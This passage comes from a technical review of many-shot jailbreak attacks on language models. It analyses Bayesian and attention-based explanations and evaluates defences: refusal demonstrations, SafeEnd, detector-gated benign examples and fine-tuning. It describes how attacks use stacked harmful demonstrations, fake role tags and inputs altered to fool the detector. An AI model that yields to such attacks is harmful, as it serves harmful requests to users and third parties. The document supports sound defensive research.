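The text-only results from Dai and Patel give a different ratio. With 64 demonstrations and the harmful ones placed last, Llama-3.1-8B complied less often than its baseline when 25% were harmful and more often when 50% were. Interpolation puts the break-even point near 40%, where one harmful demonstration offsets about one and a half benign ones. With 25% harmful demonstrations, Gemma-4-31B was far above its baseline when they came last but close to it in some other orders. The ratio therefore depends on the order of the demonstrations as well as their kind.

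### Examples and steering on one scale

Researchers can also change a model's behaviour without changing the prompt. In activation steering, they record the model's average internal activations for two contrasting sets of text, subtract one average from the other, and add a multiple of the difference while the model runs. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* proposes that steering changes the prior probability of a behaviour and demonstrations add evidence for it. In simplified notation, its formula is:

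log-odds of the behaviour = L₀ + s × m + g × N^p

Here m is the steering strength and s is the effect of each unit of steering. N is the number of demonstrations, all showing the target behaviour. The constant g sets how strongly they count as evidence, and p, which is below 1, makes each additional demonstration count for less.

Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of demonstrations at which the behaviour becomes more likely than not:

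N* = (−(L₀ + s × m) / g)^(1/p)

Suppose L₀ is −4, s and g are 1, and p is 0.5. Without steering, the switch comes at 16 demonstrations. Steering towards the behaviour with m = 1 brings it forward to 9, and steering away from it with m = −1 delays it to 25.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model answered yes-or-no questions about five personas, such as psychopathy and moral nihilism, after up to 128 demonstrations. The researchers fitted the formula to some steering strengths and used it to predict the model's behaviour at others. The average correlation between predictions and measurements was 0.98 for overall behaviour and 0.97 for switching points. Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B also gave correlations of 0.97 or 0.98 for overall behaviour.

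These results show that prompts and steering combine in a regular way, but they are a weaker test of Bayes' rule than the correlations suggest. Many of the steering strengths were only 0.1 apart, so a held-out strength often lay between two used for fitting. The measured curves also rise from near 0 to near 1, so any formula with roughly the right S shape would correlate well with them. At large steering strengths, the formula broke down and the model's answers approached chance.

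The flipped-label test was more demanding because the model had to learn new meanings for the familiar labels positive, neutral and negative, but the correlation was still 0.96. This task needed more demonstrations. In the formula, that could reflect a lower starting point or weaker evidence from each demonstration, and the correlation alone doesn't show which.

All the demonstrations in these experiments supported the same behaviour, so they didn't test what happens when examples disagree. But the derivation does imply a formula for mixed prompts:

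evidence = g × N^(p−1) × (number supporting − number opposing)

N now counts all the demonstrations. With g = 1 and p = 0.5, twelve supporting demonstrations alone contribute 3.46, and adding four opposing ones reduces this to 2. Equal numbers of supporting and opposing demonstrations cancel. This prediction applies to opposite answers about a persona, but it may not hold for harmful and harmless requests, which contradict each other less directly.

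### Do models follow Bayes' rule?

A formula can be Bayesian in form and fit well without the model using Bayes' rule. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, examined this problem by comparing a Bayesian formula with three others, including the power law from the original many-shot study. With two candidate behaviours, their formula is equivalent to:

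P(demonstrated answer) = w × P₊ + (1 − w) × P₋

odds of w = (ρ₊ / ρ₋) × (P₊ / P₋)^(Kn)

P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities of the demonstrated answer under the two behaviours, and ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the behaviours' prior probabilities. The weight w is the probability of the demonstrated behaviour after n demonstrations, and K measures how efficiently the model learns from them.

The formula separates how likely a model is to behave harmfully before it sees any demonstrations from how quickly demonstrations raise that likelihood. If each demonstration doubles the odds of the harmful behaviour, starting odds of 1 to 1,000 become even after about ten demonstrations, and starting odds of 1 to 1,000,000 after about twenty. Arora and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B had lower prior probabilities of unsafe behaviour than the base version, but that enough demonstrations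 still led it to behave unsafely.

The four formulas fitted real models about equally well. Across seven Gemma and Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters, the average error was 16.3% of the mean probability for the Bayesian formula, 16.0% for a logistic curve and 16.8% for the power law. The Bayesian formula did better on small models trained on artificial text. When Arora and colleagues fitted each formula to the first 5% of the curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian formula's error was 4.9%, compared with 6.2% for the power law. They conclude that real models' behaviour is compatible with Bayesian inference, but explicitly don't claim to prove that the models use it.

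The multimodal study's own prediction test has a similar limitation, because it doesn't evaluate the formula with α and β. It used a general logistic curve with separate coefficients for the number of harmful demonstrations, the harmful fraction, the attack's strength and the number of topics. The curve predicted success rates in unseen conditions with an average error of 3.1 percentage points, which shows that the results are predictable.

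Other studies test consequences of Bayes' rule that don't depend on the shape of a curve. One is the martingale property, which applies when the order of the data carries no information. If a Bayesian learner gives the next answer a 40% chance of being "yes", its expected prediction for the answer after that must also be 40%. For example, its estimate could rise to 55% after a "yes" and fall to 30% after a "no", since 0.4 × 55% + 0.6 × 30% = 40%. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested whether language models satisfy this property. According to *AutoElicit* (2024), they found evidence that the models violate it and argued that the models' in-context learning is therefore not Bayesian.

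A simpler test uses examples without errors. If a question mark stands for an unknown operator, "2 ? 2 = 4" fits both addition and multiplication, but adding "3 ? 5 = 8" rules out multiplication. A Bayesian learner that has identified addition can't abandon it after more correct additions. But *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) found that language models do lose correct answers as consistent evidence accumulates. Larger models were more accurate but hardly closer to the Bayesian predictions. From the smallest to the largest Qwen3.5 model tested, accuracy rose by 0.30, while the score for matching the Bayesian reference rose by only 0.04.

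Exact Bayesian inference therefore describes large language models poorly, even if small transformers can come close to it on controlled tasks. The looser idea that examples add evidence could still be a useful approximation if it predicts how mixed prompts affect a model's behaviour.

### Where adding up evidence fails

In the simple formula, each additional harmful demonstration should add the same amount to the log-odds, but in the multimodal results the later ones added less. Under the same approximation as before, each of the first four harmful images added between 0.17 and 0.26 in the seven models, and each of the next four added between 0.06 and 0.14. Part of this difference could come from a ceiling on the success rate, if p_h is well below 100%.

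Overlap between demonstrations on similar topics could also contribute, so the study subtracts a penalty for every pair of harmful demonstrations. But the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of demonstrations. If α is 0.3 and the average penalty is 0.02, the total evidence peaks at 15 or 16 demonstrations and falls back to zero at 31. Many-shot attacks keep improving well beyond that, so a fixed average penalty can't be right for long prompts.

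Dai and Patel's regression avoids this problem by using the logarithm of each count, but the break-even fraction then varies with the number of demonstrations. If the coefficient for harmful demonstrations were twice the benign one, it would take 8 benign demonstrations to cancel 2 harmful ones, so the break-even fraction would be 20% harmful. Cancelling 16 harmful demonstrations would take 288 benign ones, which lowers the fraction to about 5%. A ratio measured with eight demonstrations therefore can't safely be applied to a prompt with hundreds.

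A few harmful demonstrations can lower the attack success rate. In the multimodal study, attacks on Qwen3-VL-2B succeeded 25% to 30% of the time with one harmful demonstration as an earlier conversation turn, compared with 37% to 42% with none. The formula can't produce this drop if α is positive. Xie and colleagues saw a similar pattern on artificial tasks, where a few demonstrations sometimes made a model less accurate than none. They suggest that the prompt's unfamiliar structure distracts the model at first.

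Order is a more basic problem, because the simple formula can't produce the recency effects that Dai and Patel found. In simulations by Xie and colleagues, rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10% to 40%. A Bayesian model could give recent examples more weight if it allowed the mode to change partway through a conversation. This would be a sensible assumption about human dialogue, but nobody has shown that it predicts the size of the recency effect.

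Allowing for a change of mode would do less to explain the operator task, where one wrong example sometimes outweighed seven correct ones. If wrong answers are spread evenly over the other two operators, Bayes' rule favours the majority operator at any noise rate below two thirds. A change of rule could justify following the odd example only if that example came near the end of the prompt.

Amplification is consistent with Bayes' rule, but it contradicts the assumption that benign demonstrations always favour the safe mode. If the safe mode gives a certain helpful reply to a harmless request 95% of the time, the effect of seeing that reply still depends on how often the harmful mode would give it.

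| Probability in the harmful mode | Change in log-odds per demonstration | Odds of the harmful mode after 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +0.05 | 2.8 times as high |
| 95% | 0 | Unchanged |
| 90% | −0.05 | About a third as high |

In the first row, the harmful mode answers everything, while the safe mode occasionally refuses harmless requests by mistake. In the last row, the harmful mode is also less helpful on ordinary requests. The account can therefore fit amplification in the early OLMo checkpoint, no effect in the final one and dilution in Llama. This flexibility is also a weakness, because researchers cannot observe the probabilities and can choose them after seeing the result.

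A term for prompt length has a similar problem. It can describe the effects of meaningless padding, but it does not follow from Bayes' rule.

### A copied opening in a refusal

If a model had a single hidden switch between safe and harmful behaviour, it would follow the demonstrations when it complied and ignore them when it refused. Dai and Patel tested whether models work this way by adding the same opening words to every answer in the demonstrations, using a neutral opening in one version and a phrase agreeing to help in the other. The prompts contained 32 harmful and 32 benign demonstrations.

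Llama copied the examples' neutral opening in 86.9% of its refusals, so it had evidently learned their format even when it didn't follow them in answering the request. Across all its responses, it copied the opening between 86% and 92% of the time at every mixture tested, including the one that made it comply less often than its baseline.

Gemma copied the agreeing phrase in 52.1% of its compliant replies but in only 0.1% of its refusals, whereas Llama copied it in 51.5% of its refusals. This phrase allows a fair comparison between the models. Gemma rarely copied the neutral opening at all, so the neutral version provides much less information about its refusals.

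Llama's results are good evidence against a single switch that controls the whole reply. Gemma's results are compatible with one, since refusing seems to override the format. A Bayesian account could explain both by using separate probabilities for format and compliance, and letting a refusal block the format in Gemma. But it would then need more than two modes, and a different structure for each model.

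The agreeing phrase also affected compliance, raising it by 9 to 16 percentage points in Llama and OLMo but lowering it by 19 to 23 points in Gemma. An answer that begins by agreeing to help is, if anything, a clearer demonstration of compliance, so on a simple evidence account the phrase should not have lowered compliance in any model. Dai and Patel suggest that it may make Gemma more cautious or disrupt the format Gemma normally uses when it complies, but they didn't test either explanation.

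### Copying by attention heads

The main alternative to the Bayesian explanation is that models copy answers from earlier examples, using attention heads such as false induction heads and reader heads. Researchers found direct evidence for this in classification tasks by disabling these heads or replacing their outputs, whereas the Bayesian studies mostly infer a hidden belief from the model's behaviour.

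The two explanations could both be true. Bigelow and colleagues cite the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis, which separate the problem a system solves from the procedure and machinery it uses to solve it. For example, we can describe a pocket calculator as adding numbers or describe how its circuits work, and both descriptions are correct. Similarly, attention heads could be the machinery that carries out an approximate Bayesian calculation.

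*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) describes a case where copying and Bayesian inference give the same answer. It studies Markov chains, sequences in which the next symbol depends only on the last few. In the simplest version, the best Bayesian prediction comes from counting what followed the same symbols earlier and adding a small constant to each count. Suppose "negative" has followed a complaint three times and "positive" once. With a constant of 1, the probability of "negative" after the next complaint is (3 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 67%. Attention heads that look up earlier matches and count what came next could compute this, so finding copying heads in a model doesn't rule out Bayesian inference.

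The explanations conflict over what happens when a prompt gets longer but keeps the same mixture of demonstrations. The simple Bayesian formula adds evidence, while an attention head averages it. Suppose half of the demonstrations are harmful, α is 0.3 and β is 0.1. The Bayesian formula would raise the log-odds by 0.8 with 8 demonstrations and by 12.8 with 128. An attention head that averaged over the same mixture would produce about the same output at both lengths.

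Dai and Patel's significance tests give a hint about which is closer to the truth. Every test used the same number of replies, so similar p-values suggest similar gaps between the compliance rates at the five harmful fractions. For Gemma, the p-value was about 10⁻²³⁵ with 16 demonstrations and 10⁻²²⁷ with 128. If evidence simply added up, the differences in log-odds between the fractions should have been eight times as large with 128.

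This favours averaging, or at least strongly diminishing returns, but recency could also explain it because the harmful demonstrations always came last in these tests. With 128 demonstrations, 25% of them harmful, the last 32 were all harmful, as they were in the prompts with only harmful demonstrations. Repeating the comparison in random order, with neutral text added to keep every prompt the same length, would remove both recency and length as explanations.

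## Can inserting good examples protect a model?

If harmful demonstrations can weaken a model's safety training, a developer could try to counteract them by adding refusal demonstrations or benign ones to the same prompt. How much benign demonstrations help depends on whether they dilute the effect of the harmful ones in that model.

### A few refusals before the request

*Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposed the refusal version, called In-Context Defense. The developer collects a few harmful requests, pairs each with a refusal, and puts the pairs before the user's message. The original tests used one or two refusals.

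Most of the attacks in those tests contained no harmful demonstrations. One attack took a string of text computed on other models and added it to a harmful request. Another used a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly. The table lists the attack success rates.

| Model | Added string, no defence | Added string, two refusals | Rewritten request, no defence | Rewritten request, two refusals |
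|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60% | 4% | 59% | 48% |
| Llama 2 7B | 21% | 0% | 26% | 2% |
| Qwen 7B | 35% | 21% | 43% | 12% |
| GPT-4 | 1% | 0% | 20% | 2% |

The defence was weaker when the attacker computed the string with the refusals already in the prompt. In that case, two refusals lowered the attack's average success rate on the three open models from 65% to 40%. The refusal demonstrations used requests from the same benchmark as the test requests, so the defence may be less effective on unfamiliar requests.

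Wei and colleagues give a mathematical argument for why so few refusals should be enough. As in the two-mode Bayesian account, λ is the prior probability of the harmful mode. Each demonstration adds at least Δ to the log-odds of the mode it supports. To bring the model's risk within ε of the risk in the harmful or safe mode, it is sufficient to use:

harmful demonstrations ≥ (ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε)) / Δ

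refusals ≥ (ln 2 + ln(1/(1 − λ)) + ln(1/ε)) / Δ

The formula for refusals assumes nobody is attacking the model, so it can't show how many refusals would stop an attack. If λ is 0.1%, ε is 1% and Δ is 1, the formulas give 13 harmful demonstrations for an attacker and 6 refusals for a developer. The developer doesn't need those 6 refusals when there is no attack, because the model is in the harmful mode only 0.1% of the time and is already within 1% of the safe mode.

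### Refusals against many harmful examples

Wei and colleagues ran a better test on Vicuna-7B. They put the developer's refusals and the attacker's harmful demonstrations in the same prompt, with the refusals first.

| Harmful demonstrations | No defence | One refusal | Two refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 2% | 1% |
| 5 | 45% | 38% | 36% |
| 10 | 87% | 59% | 56% |

Inserting one example of a refusal nearly cancelled the effect of one harmful demonstration, but the attack still succeeded more than half the time when there were ten. The first refusal lowered the attack's success rate by only 7 points against five harmful demonstrations but by 28 points against ten, so the protection didn't fade steadily as harmful demonstrations were added. A second refusal added little protection, however many harmful demonstrations the prompt contained.

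Anil and colleagues tested the same defence on Claude 2.0 with up to 205 harmful demonstrations. They recorded Claude's own replies to 20 harmful questions, checked that these were refusals, and put the same 20 questions and refusals at the start of every prompt. At 205 harmful demonstrations, the defence reduced the attack success rate only from 61% to 54%.

A written warning worked far better, cutting the rate from 61% to 2%. It told Claude that the next question might be an attempt to trick it into acting against its values, but might also be harmless. A short reminder followed the question. The paper's main text reports these figures for deceptive requests, while its appendix describes 256 questions from all four harm categories. The appendix is probably right, because the undefended rate of 61% is closer to the main experiment's average over the four categories (59%) than to its rate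 for deception alone (72.7%).

This comparison doesn't show that instructions work better than examples in general. The refusals came only at the start, more than 200 demonstrations before the question, while the warning came at both the start and the end. Anil and colleagues report results only for the two parts of the warning together, so the final reminder may account for most of the warning's effect. They left the warning's effect on ordinary requests to later research.

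A fixed set of refusals probably protects a model less as an attack grows. If demonstrations add up as evidence, the refusals subtract a fixed amount, which the attacker can outweigh with more harmful examples. For instance, if each refusal cancelled three harmful demonstrations, 20 refusals would cancel 60 out of 205 and leave 145. If attention heads average over demonstrations instead, the refusals' share of the average shrinks as harmful examples are added.

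| Harmful demonstrations | Refusals | Refusals as a share of all demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 | 71% |
| 32 | 20 | 38% |
| 128 | 20 | 14% |
| 205 | 20 | 9% |

Refusals at the start of the prompt also get further from the final request as the attack grows, so they would have less influence if models give more weight to recent examples. A developer could add refusals in proportion to the length of the attack, but Anil and colleagues consider this impractical.

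### One refusal at the end

Chen and colleagues' defence, SafeEnd, adds one fixed refusal demonstration after the user's final request. To test the effect of position, they compared this with putting the same demonstration at the start of the prompt or in the middle of the harmful examples. The table gives the success rates of many-shot attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for two benchmarks.

| Position of the refusal | HarmBench | AdvBench |
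|---|---|---|
| No refusal | 63.5% | 74.8% |
| Start | 58.0% | 69.0% |
| Middle | 42.5% | 51.2% |
| After the request | 4.2% | 4.5% |

One refusal at the start of the prompt lowered the attack's success rate by about 6 points, similar to the 7-point improvement Claude 2.0 got from 20 refusals. Placed after the request, one refusal lowered it by about 60 to 70 points. With this placement, called SafeEnd, the success rate on Llama stayed at or below about 4% as the number of harmful demonstrations grew from 32 to 256, and three other models did at least as well. A simple sum of evidence can't explain this, because one refusal would have to outweigh 256 harmful examples when it comes at the end of the prompt but fail to outweigh 32 when it comes at the start.

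Chen and colleagues propose that each harmful demonstration acts like a small training step that moves the model's representation of the request away from refusal, and that the safety demonstration causes a larger step back. But a standard language model processes text from left to right, so text after the request can change only the reply that follows, not how the model represented the request. A larger step back also wouldn't explain why the same refusal had so little effect at the start.

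A simpler possibility is that the model continues the last exchange it read, which is a refusal. But it doesn't repeat the refusal every time. On two sets of harmless requests, Llama's refusal rates rose only from 9.0% to 9.2% and from 8.0% to 8.4%. Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 19.3% to 19.7% and from 1.6% to 3.2%. Chen and colleagues didn't report a test with the refusal immediately before the request, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from the refusal being near the end and how much from it coming after the request.

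The size of the improvement is also somewhat uncertain. The main results, described as using 32 harmful demonstrations, list an attack success rate of 39.5% for Qwen2.5-7B without the defence. In the test of different attack lengths, that rate is 22.0% at 32 demonstrations and reaches 39.5% only at 256. The defended rate is low in either case, but the drop at 32 demonstrations is probably about half as large as the main results suggest.

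In the same tests, an In-Context Defense with ten examples lowered Llama's rate on HarmBench only from 63.5% to 55.0%. The rates for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were already near 10% and fell by less than one percentage point.

### Inserting benign examples only when needed

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* develops the other kind of defence, based on benign demonstrations. Adding them to every prompt made the models worse at ordinary tasks, so the researchers added a detector that decides when to use them. The defence works as follows:

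1. The detector, a separate small model, gives the input a harmfulness score between 0 and 1.
2. If the score is below a lower threshold, the main model receives the prompt unchanged.
3. If the score is above an upper threshold, the system refuses.
4. If the score is in between, the system inserts benign demonstrations after the user's examples and immediately before the final request.

The researchers trained the detector on 520 harmful inputs and 520 ordinary questions about images. They then chose the thresholds by minimising a combined loss:

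total loss = loss on harmless questions + μ × loss on harmful requests

The first part is small when the defended model gives correct answers, and the second is small when it gives safe ones. A larger μ puts more weight on safety. Abrupt thresholds are hard to train, so the researchers temporarily replaced them with a smooth function of the score u:

gate = σ(10(u − lower threshold)) × σ(10(upper threshold − u))

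Here σ is the sigmoid function. With made-up thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8, the gate is 0.91 at a score of 0.5, 0.50 at 0.2 and 0.12 at 0. Because the gate changes gradually, small changes in the thresholds cause small changes in the loss, so training can adjust the thresholds. After training, the system goes back to abrupt thresholds.

The next table compares defences on Qwen3-VL-8B. The attacks used eight harmful demonstrations with altered text, and the defences added five demonstrations. Utility is the average score on eight ordinary benchmarks.

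| Defence | Attack success rate | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1% | 72.1 |
| In-Context Defense | 41.0% | 71.6 |
| Benign examples in every prompt | 36.5% | 70.3 |
| Benign examples with the detector | 24.4% | 71.5 |

The detector version was the safest and kept nearly all of the model's utility. It also had the lowest attack success rates on image attacks, combined attacks and two other safety benchmarks. It was safer than In-Context Defense, and their utility scores were almost the same.

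The table doesn't show that benign answers protect better than refusals, because the two kinds of demonstration also used different images and the paper uses "benign" loosely.

Even without harmful demonstrations, the attack still alters the final request, and it succeeded on 21.5% of text requests, 26.3% of image requests and 35.4% of combined ones. With eight harmful demonstrations and the detector defence, the rates were 24.4%, 25.6% and 28.0%. The defence therefore removed roughly as much risk as the harmful demonstrations had added, but many attacks still succeeded.

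### How much do the examples contribute?

The system refuses some requests outright, so the benign examples account for only part of the improvement. The researchers removed each part of the system in turn to measure its contribution.

| Attack | No defence | Outright refusals only | Inserted examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 57.7% | 46.8% | 34.9% | 25.6% |
| Text | 53.1% | 45.1% | 30.1% | 24.4% |
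| Image and text | 58.5% | 48.9% | 37.2% | 28.0% |

For text attacks, outright refusals alone lowered the success rate by 8.0 points, examples alone by 22.9, and both together by 28.7. The separate reductions add up to more than the reduction from using both because some requests would have been safe with either part alone. Averaged with and without refusals, the examples' contribution is about three quarters of the total reduction for text attacks and a little over two thirds for image and combined attacks.

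The system refused 21.5% of the harmful text inputs outright, but this lowered their success rate by only 8.0 points. About 37% of the refused inputs would therefore have succeeded without a defence, compared with 57% of the others. The detector was most confident about requests that the main model was already more likely to refuse.

Inserting benign examples only when the detector selected a prompt, without outright refusals, gave an attack success rate of 30.1%, compared with 36.5% for inserting benign examples in every prompt. Using the same examples less often can't make them more protective, so the two methods probably used different examples or put them in different places. For text attacks, the full defence beats constant insertion by 12.1 points. Outright refusals account for 5.7 of those points. The paper doesn't explain the other 6.3, and they aren't evidence that selective insertion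 is safer in itself.

### Attacks on the detector

Attackers can also target the detector. The researchers altered the inputs to lower the detector's score while keeping the attack effective. With the largest alterations, the success rate of text attacks on Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 24.4% to 45.2%, not far below the 53.1% without a defence. A more robust detector reduced it to 39.2%. For image attacks, the success rate rose from 25.6% to 46.8%, and the more robust detector reduced it to 40.8%.

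Both text figures are worse than the 36.5% for putting benign examples in every prompt. That method has no detector to fool, so it might be safer against an attacker who knows about the defence. This is only a guess, because the researchers don't report how it performed against the same altered inputs.

Varied harmful examples may be another weakness. In one illustration, the researchers combined the same harmful request with harmful demonstrations from two categories, then from four. The detector defence stopped the first attack, but none of the tested defences stopped the second. This is only one request, and the detector defence stopped many four-category attacks in the main experiment. Still, a fixed set of benign examples may not counter every kind of harmful example equally well. The researchers suggest matching the benign examples to the category of harm, but they didn't do so because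 it would need a more complex detector.

### Accuracy, refusals and context

Inserting good examples into harmless requests makes a model perform worse on them. In a separate test, eight benign demonstrations lowered the average utility of Qwen3-VL-2B from 59.2 to 56.1 and of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B from 79.1 to 76.8. With five demonstrations, the scores were 57.4 and 77.6, so adding more to keep up with a longer attack would probably lower the scores further.

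Refusal demonstrations seem to reduce a model's usefulness less. In the original tests of In-Context Defense, adding two refusals lowered Vicuna's average on a set of language tasks from 70.3 to 69.8 and raised GPT-4's from 88.1 to 89.4. Wei and colleagues concluded that the defence was harmless. But these tasks weren't designed to detect the most obvious risk of showing a model refusals, which is that it will decline harmless requests because they sound dangerous (over-refusal).

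A detector limits how much the defence affects harmless requests, but it will sometimes be wrong. With a single threshold of 0.5, the detector flagged 2.4% of harmless inputs and missed 3.3% of harmful ones. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are attacks. The detector would flag about 97 attacks and 2,400 harmless requests, so 96% of the flagged requests would be harmless. Refusing them all would be a serious nuisance to users. Inserting benign examples would disrupt each wrongly flagged request much less, which is a good reason to have a middle option between answering and refusing.

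When the thresholds were set with more weight on safety (μ raised from 0.7 to 1.0), the text attack success rate fell from 24.4% to 22.1%, but utility also fell, from 71.5 to 70.1, slightly below the score when every prompt included benign examples.

Both defences increase response time modestly. The detector defence raised the average response time of Qwen3-VL-8B from 1.34 to 1.52 seconds, or 13.4%. The detector takes about the same time whatever model it protects, so the percentage increase was higher for the smallest model (17.6%) than for the largest (9.4%). SafeEnd added about 0.05 seconds on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 64 harmful demonstrations.

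Examples also use up context. If a refusal demonstration takes 60 tokens, 20 of them take 1,200. That is trivial for a model with a million-token window, but it would fill 29% of Llama 2's 4,096-token window.

### When good examples make a model less safe

Adding examples can weaken another defence, the system prompt. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined examples with two kinds of system prompt in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*. A role prompt told the model that it was a safe and helpful assistant, while a task prompt told it that its task was to give safe and helpful responses. Both also told it to refuse harmful requests. The added examples were either three benign demonstrations or three refusals.

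They used six kinds of attack, none of them many-shot. The table gives the share of safe replies on AdvBench with each prompt, followed by the change in percentage points after adding examples.

| Model | Role prompt | + benign | + refusals | Task prompt | + benign | + refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu 7B | 94.9% | +4.3 | +3.9 | 96.0% | −1.9 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.8% | +1.0 | −1.9 | 93.1% | +4.7 | −10.7 |
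| Llama 2 7B | 95.5% | −0.4 | +2.2 | 92.7% | −9.7 | +0.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 94.6% | +0.6 | +4.5 | 96.5% | −21.2 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode | 90.8% | −5.0 | −13.2 | 77.4% | −4.9 | −15.9 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that examples strengthen role prompts and weaken task prompts. The damage to task prompts is fairly clear, but the benefit to role prompts is not. They report average gains of about 2 points for role prompts, but those averages leave out the reasoning mode, which their averages for task prompts include. When the reasoning mode is included, making five rows, the average change for role prompts is +0.1 points with benign examples and −0.9 with refusals. Across the study's four datasets, the averages are −0.6 and −0.9.

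They suggest that examples reinforce the role but draw attention away from the task. They also argue that a role prompt benefits from coming at the start of the context. But a task prompt comes there too, so position can't explain the difference.

The most worrying result is for Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode, where the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. With the role prompt, adding three refusals lowered the share of safe replies from 90.8% to 77.6%, more than doubling the share of unsafe replies. This is only one model, but it means developers can't assume that showing a model refusals will make it refuse more often. Work on *PANDAS* indicates that attackers can also exploit a refusal inside a hostile context.

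Dai and Patel also found no clear dilution from benign examples in models such as OLMo and GPT-OSS. Inserting them in those models' prompts would reduce accuracy and use up context for little or no protection. The detector defence puts benign examples closer to the request than Dai and Patel did, which might make them more useful, but its developers tested it only on four Qwen models and one Kimi model.

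## Can training make a model resist a bad context?

Unlike refusals, benign examples and detectors, which protect a model by changing its prompt, training changes the model itself. It could therefore make harmful demonstrations less effective without using up context.

How much protection training gives depends on whether it changes the intercept C or the exponent α of the power law. If the floor K is zero, an attacker who needs to bring the negative log-likelihood down to some level L must supply this many demonstrations:

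n = (C / L)^(1/α)

Doubling C multiplies that number by 2^(1/α), which is 4 if α is 0.5 and 1,024 if α is 0.1. A higher intercept can therefore delay an attack for a long time, but it can't stop one of unlimited length.

### Training that raises only the intercept

Anil and colleagues measured how the intercept and the exponent changed during the two usual kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example replies, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scores given to its own replies. Both raised the intercept, so harmful answers became less likely when the prompt contained few examples, but neither lowered the exponent.

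They then trained directly against the attack. For supervised fine-tuning, they wrote prompts with up to ten harmful demonstrations, paired them with harmless replies, and tested the model on prompts with up to 30 demonstrations. For reinforcement learning, they used a smaller Claude 2.0 model and had a second model penalise harmful replies to attacks of the same length. The intercept rose again and the exponent stayed about the same. Devoting up to half of the reinforcement learning prompts to attacks made no qualitative difference, and the floor K didn't change much either.

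Anil and colleagues accept that a higher intercept might be enough to protect a model with a limited context window, but they worry that other attacks can lower it again. The many-shot attack needed fewer demonstrations when they combined it with a different attack.

The same experiments included prompts full of good examples. After enough supervised fine-tuning, adding more of these no longer made good replies more likely, presumably because the model already gave them. This suggests that inserting good examples does little to improve a well-trained model's replies. But these prompts contained no harmful demonstrations, so the result doesn't rule out that good examples help during an attack.

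### Fine-tuning on longer attacks

Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery, who also worked on the original many-shot study, got a better result in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot attacks containing 8 to 49 demonstrations of the assistant answering harmful questions, or 8 to 65 of it insulting the user. Each attack ended with a proper reply, and the model learned only from that reply. The rest were ordinary conversations and some number puzzles that the model had to solve from examples, included to preserve its normal abilities.

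Half of the attacks used the model's real role tags, the markers that show where a user's or assistant's turn begins, and half used made-up tags. The difference matters because a company that hosts a model can delete the real tags from user input, a defence called input sanitisation. An attacker then has to mark the fake turns in some other way.

The test used four collections of attacks, two of them from sources not in the training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo judged 100 replies per condition. The table gives the share of inappropriate replies, averaged over the two judges, after 48 demonstrations (28 for the second new collection).

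| Collection | Original, real tags | Original, made-up tags | Fine-tuned, real tags | Fine-tuned, made-up tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, used in training | 45% | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Harmful questions, first new source | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful questions, second new source | 21.5% | 0% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Insults, used in training | 96.5% | 63.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the attack in all four collections. For harmful questions, removing the real tags worked just as well and required no training. Removing them was much less effective against insults, although the exact figure is uncertain because the judges disagreed (73% and 54%). Fine-tuning also protects a model that other people download and run, even if they don't delete any tags.

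The slopes on log-log axes matter more for long attacks, because extra demonstrations keep strengthening an attack only if the slope is negative. With real tags, fine-tuning changed the slope for insults from −0.013 to +0.001. The slopes for the two new collections ended at +0.010 and +0.002, so extra harmful demonstrations made a harmful answer slightly less likely, if they had any effect.

The exception was the collection of harmful questions used in training, where the slope after fine-tuning was still −0.011, less than half as steep as before. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the model would begin to give harmful answers at about 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens. An attack of that length is possible, since Kim and colleagues ran the same model with up to about 128,000 tokens. Ackerman and Panickssery treat it as out of reach because they give the model's context window as 8,192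 tokens. Their estimate is rough because it extends a line fitted to at most 48 demonstrations, and nobody seems to have checked it.

Two other approaches in the paper were less useful. Adding vectors to the model's internal activations either had too little effect or also disrupted the model's normal use of the prompt. Training the model on the fake assistant's bad replies as well as the proper final reply flattened the slopes very effectively, but the researchers abandoned this approach because the model might have been learning the bad behaviour.

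### Side effects of the fine-tuning

Ackerman and Panickssery checked whether the fine-tuned model could still learn from harmless examples, using a task that gave no instructions. The model saw up to 64 examples, each pairing a string of 16 ones and zeros with a string of 16 "evens" and "odds", and had to work out the rule. The fine-tuned model did essentially as well as the original.

This is good evidence that a model can resist harmful examples and still learn from harmless ones, but it comes from only one task, and the training data included number puzzles in a similar format. A harder test would use harmless examples that contradict what the model already knows, such as flipped labels. Training a model to distrust a fake assistant might also make it less willing to follow those examples.

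On 200 harmless requests that sound dangerous, the fine-tuned model refused significantly less often than the original, and it refused harmful requests at least as often. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversation, was 7.73 out of 10, compared with 7.85 before fine-tuning, a difference that chance could easily explain.

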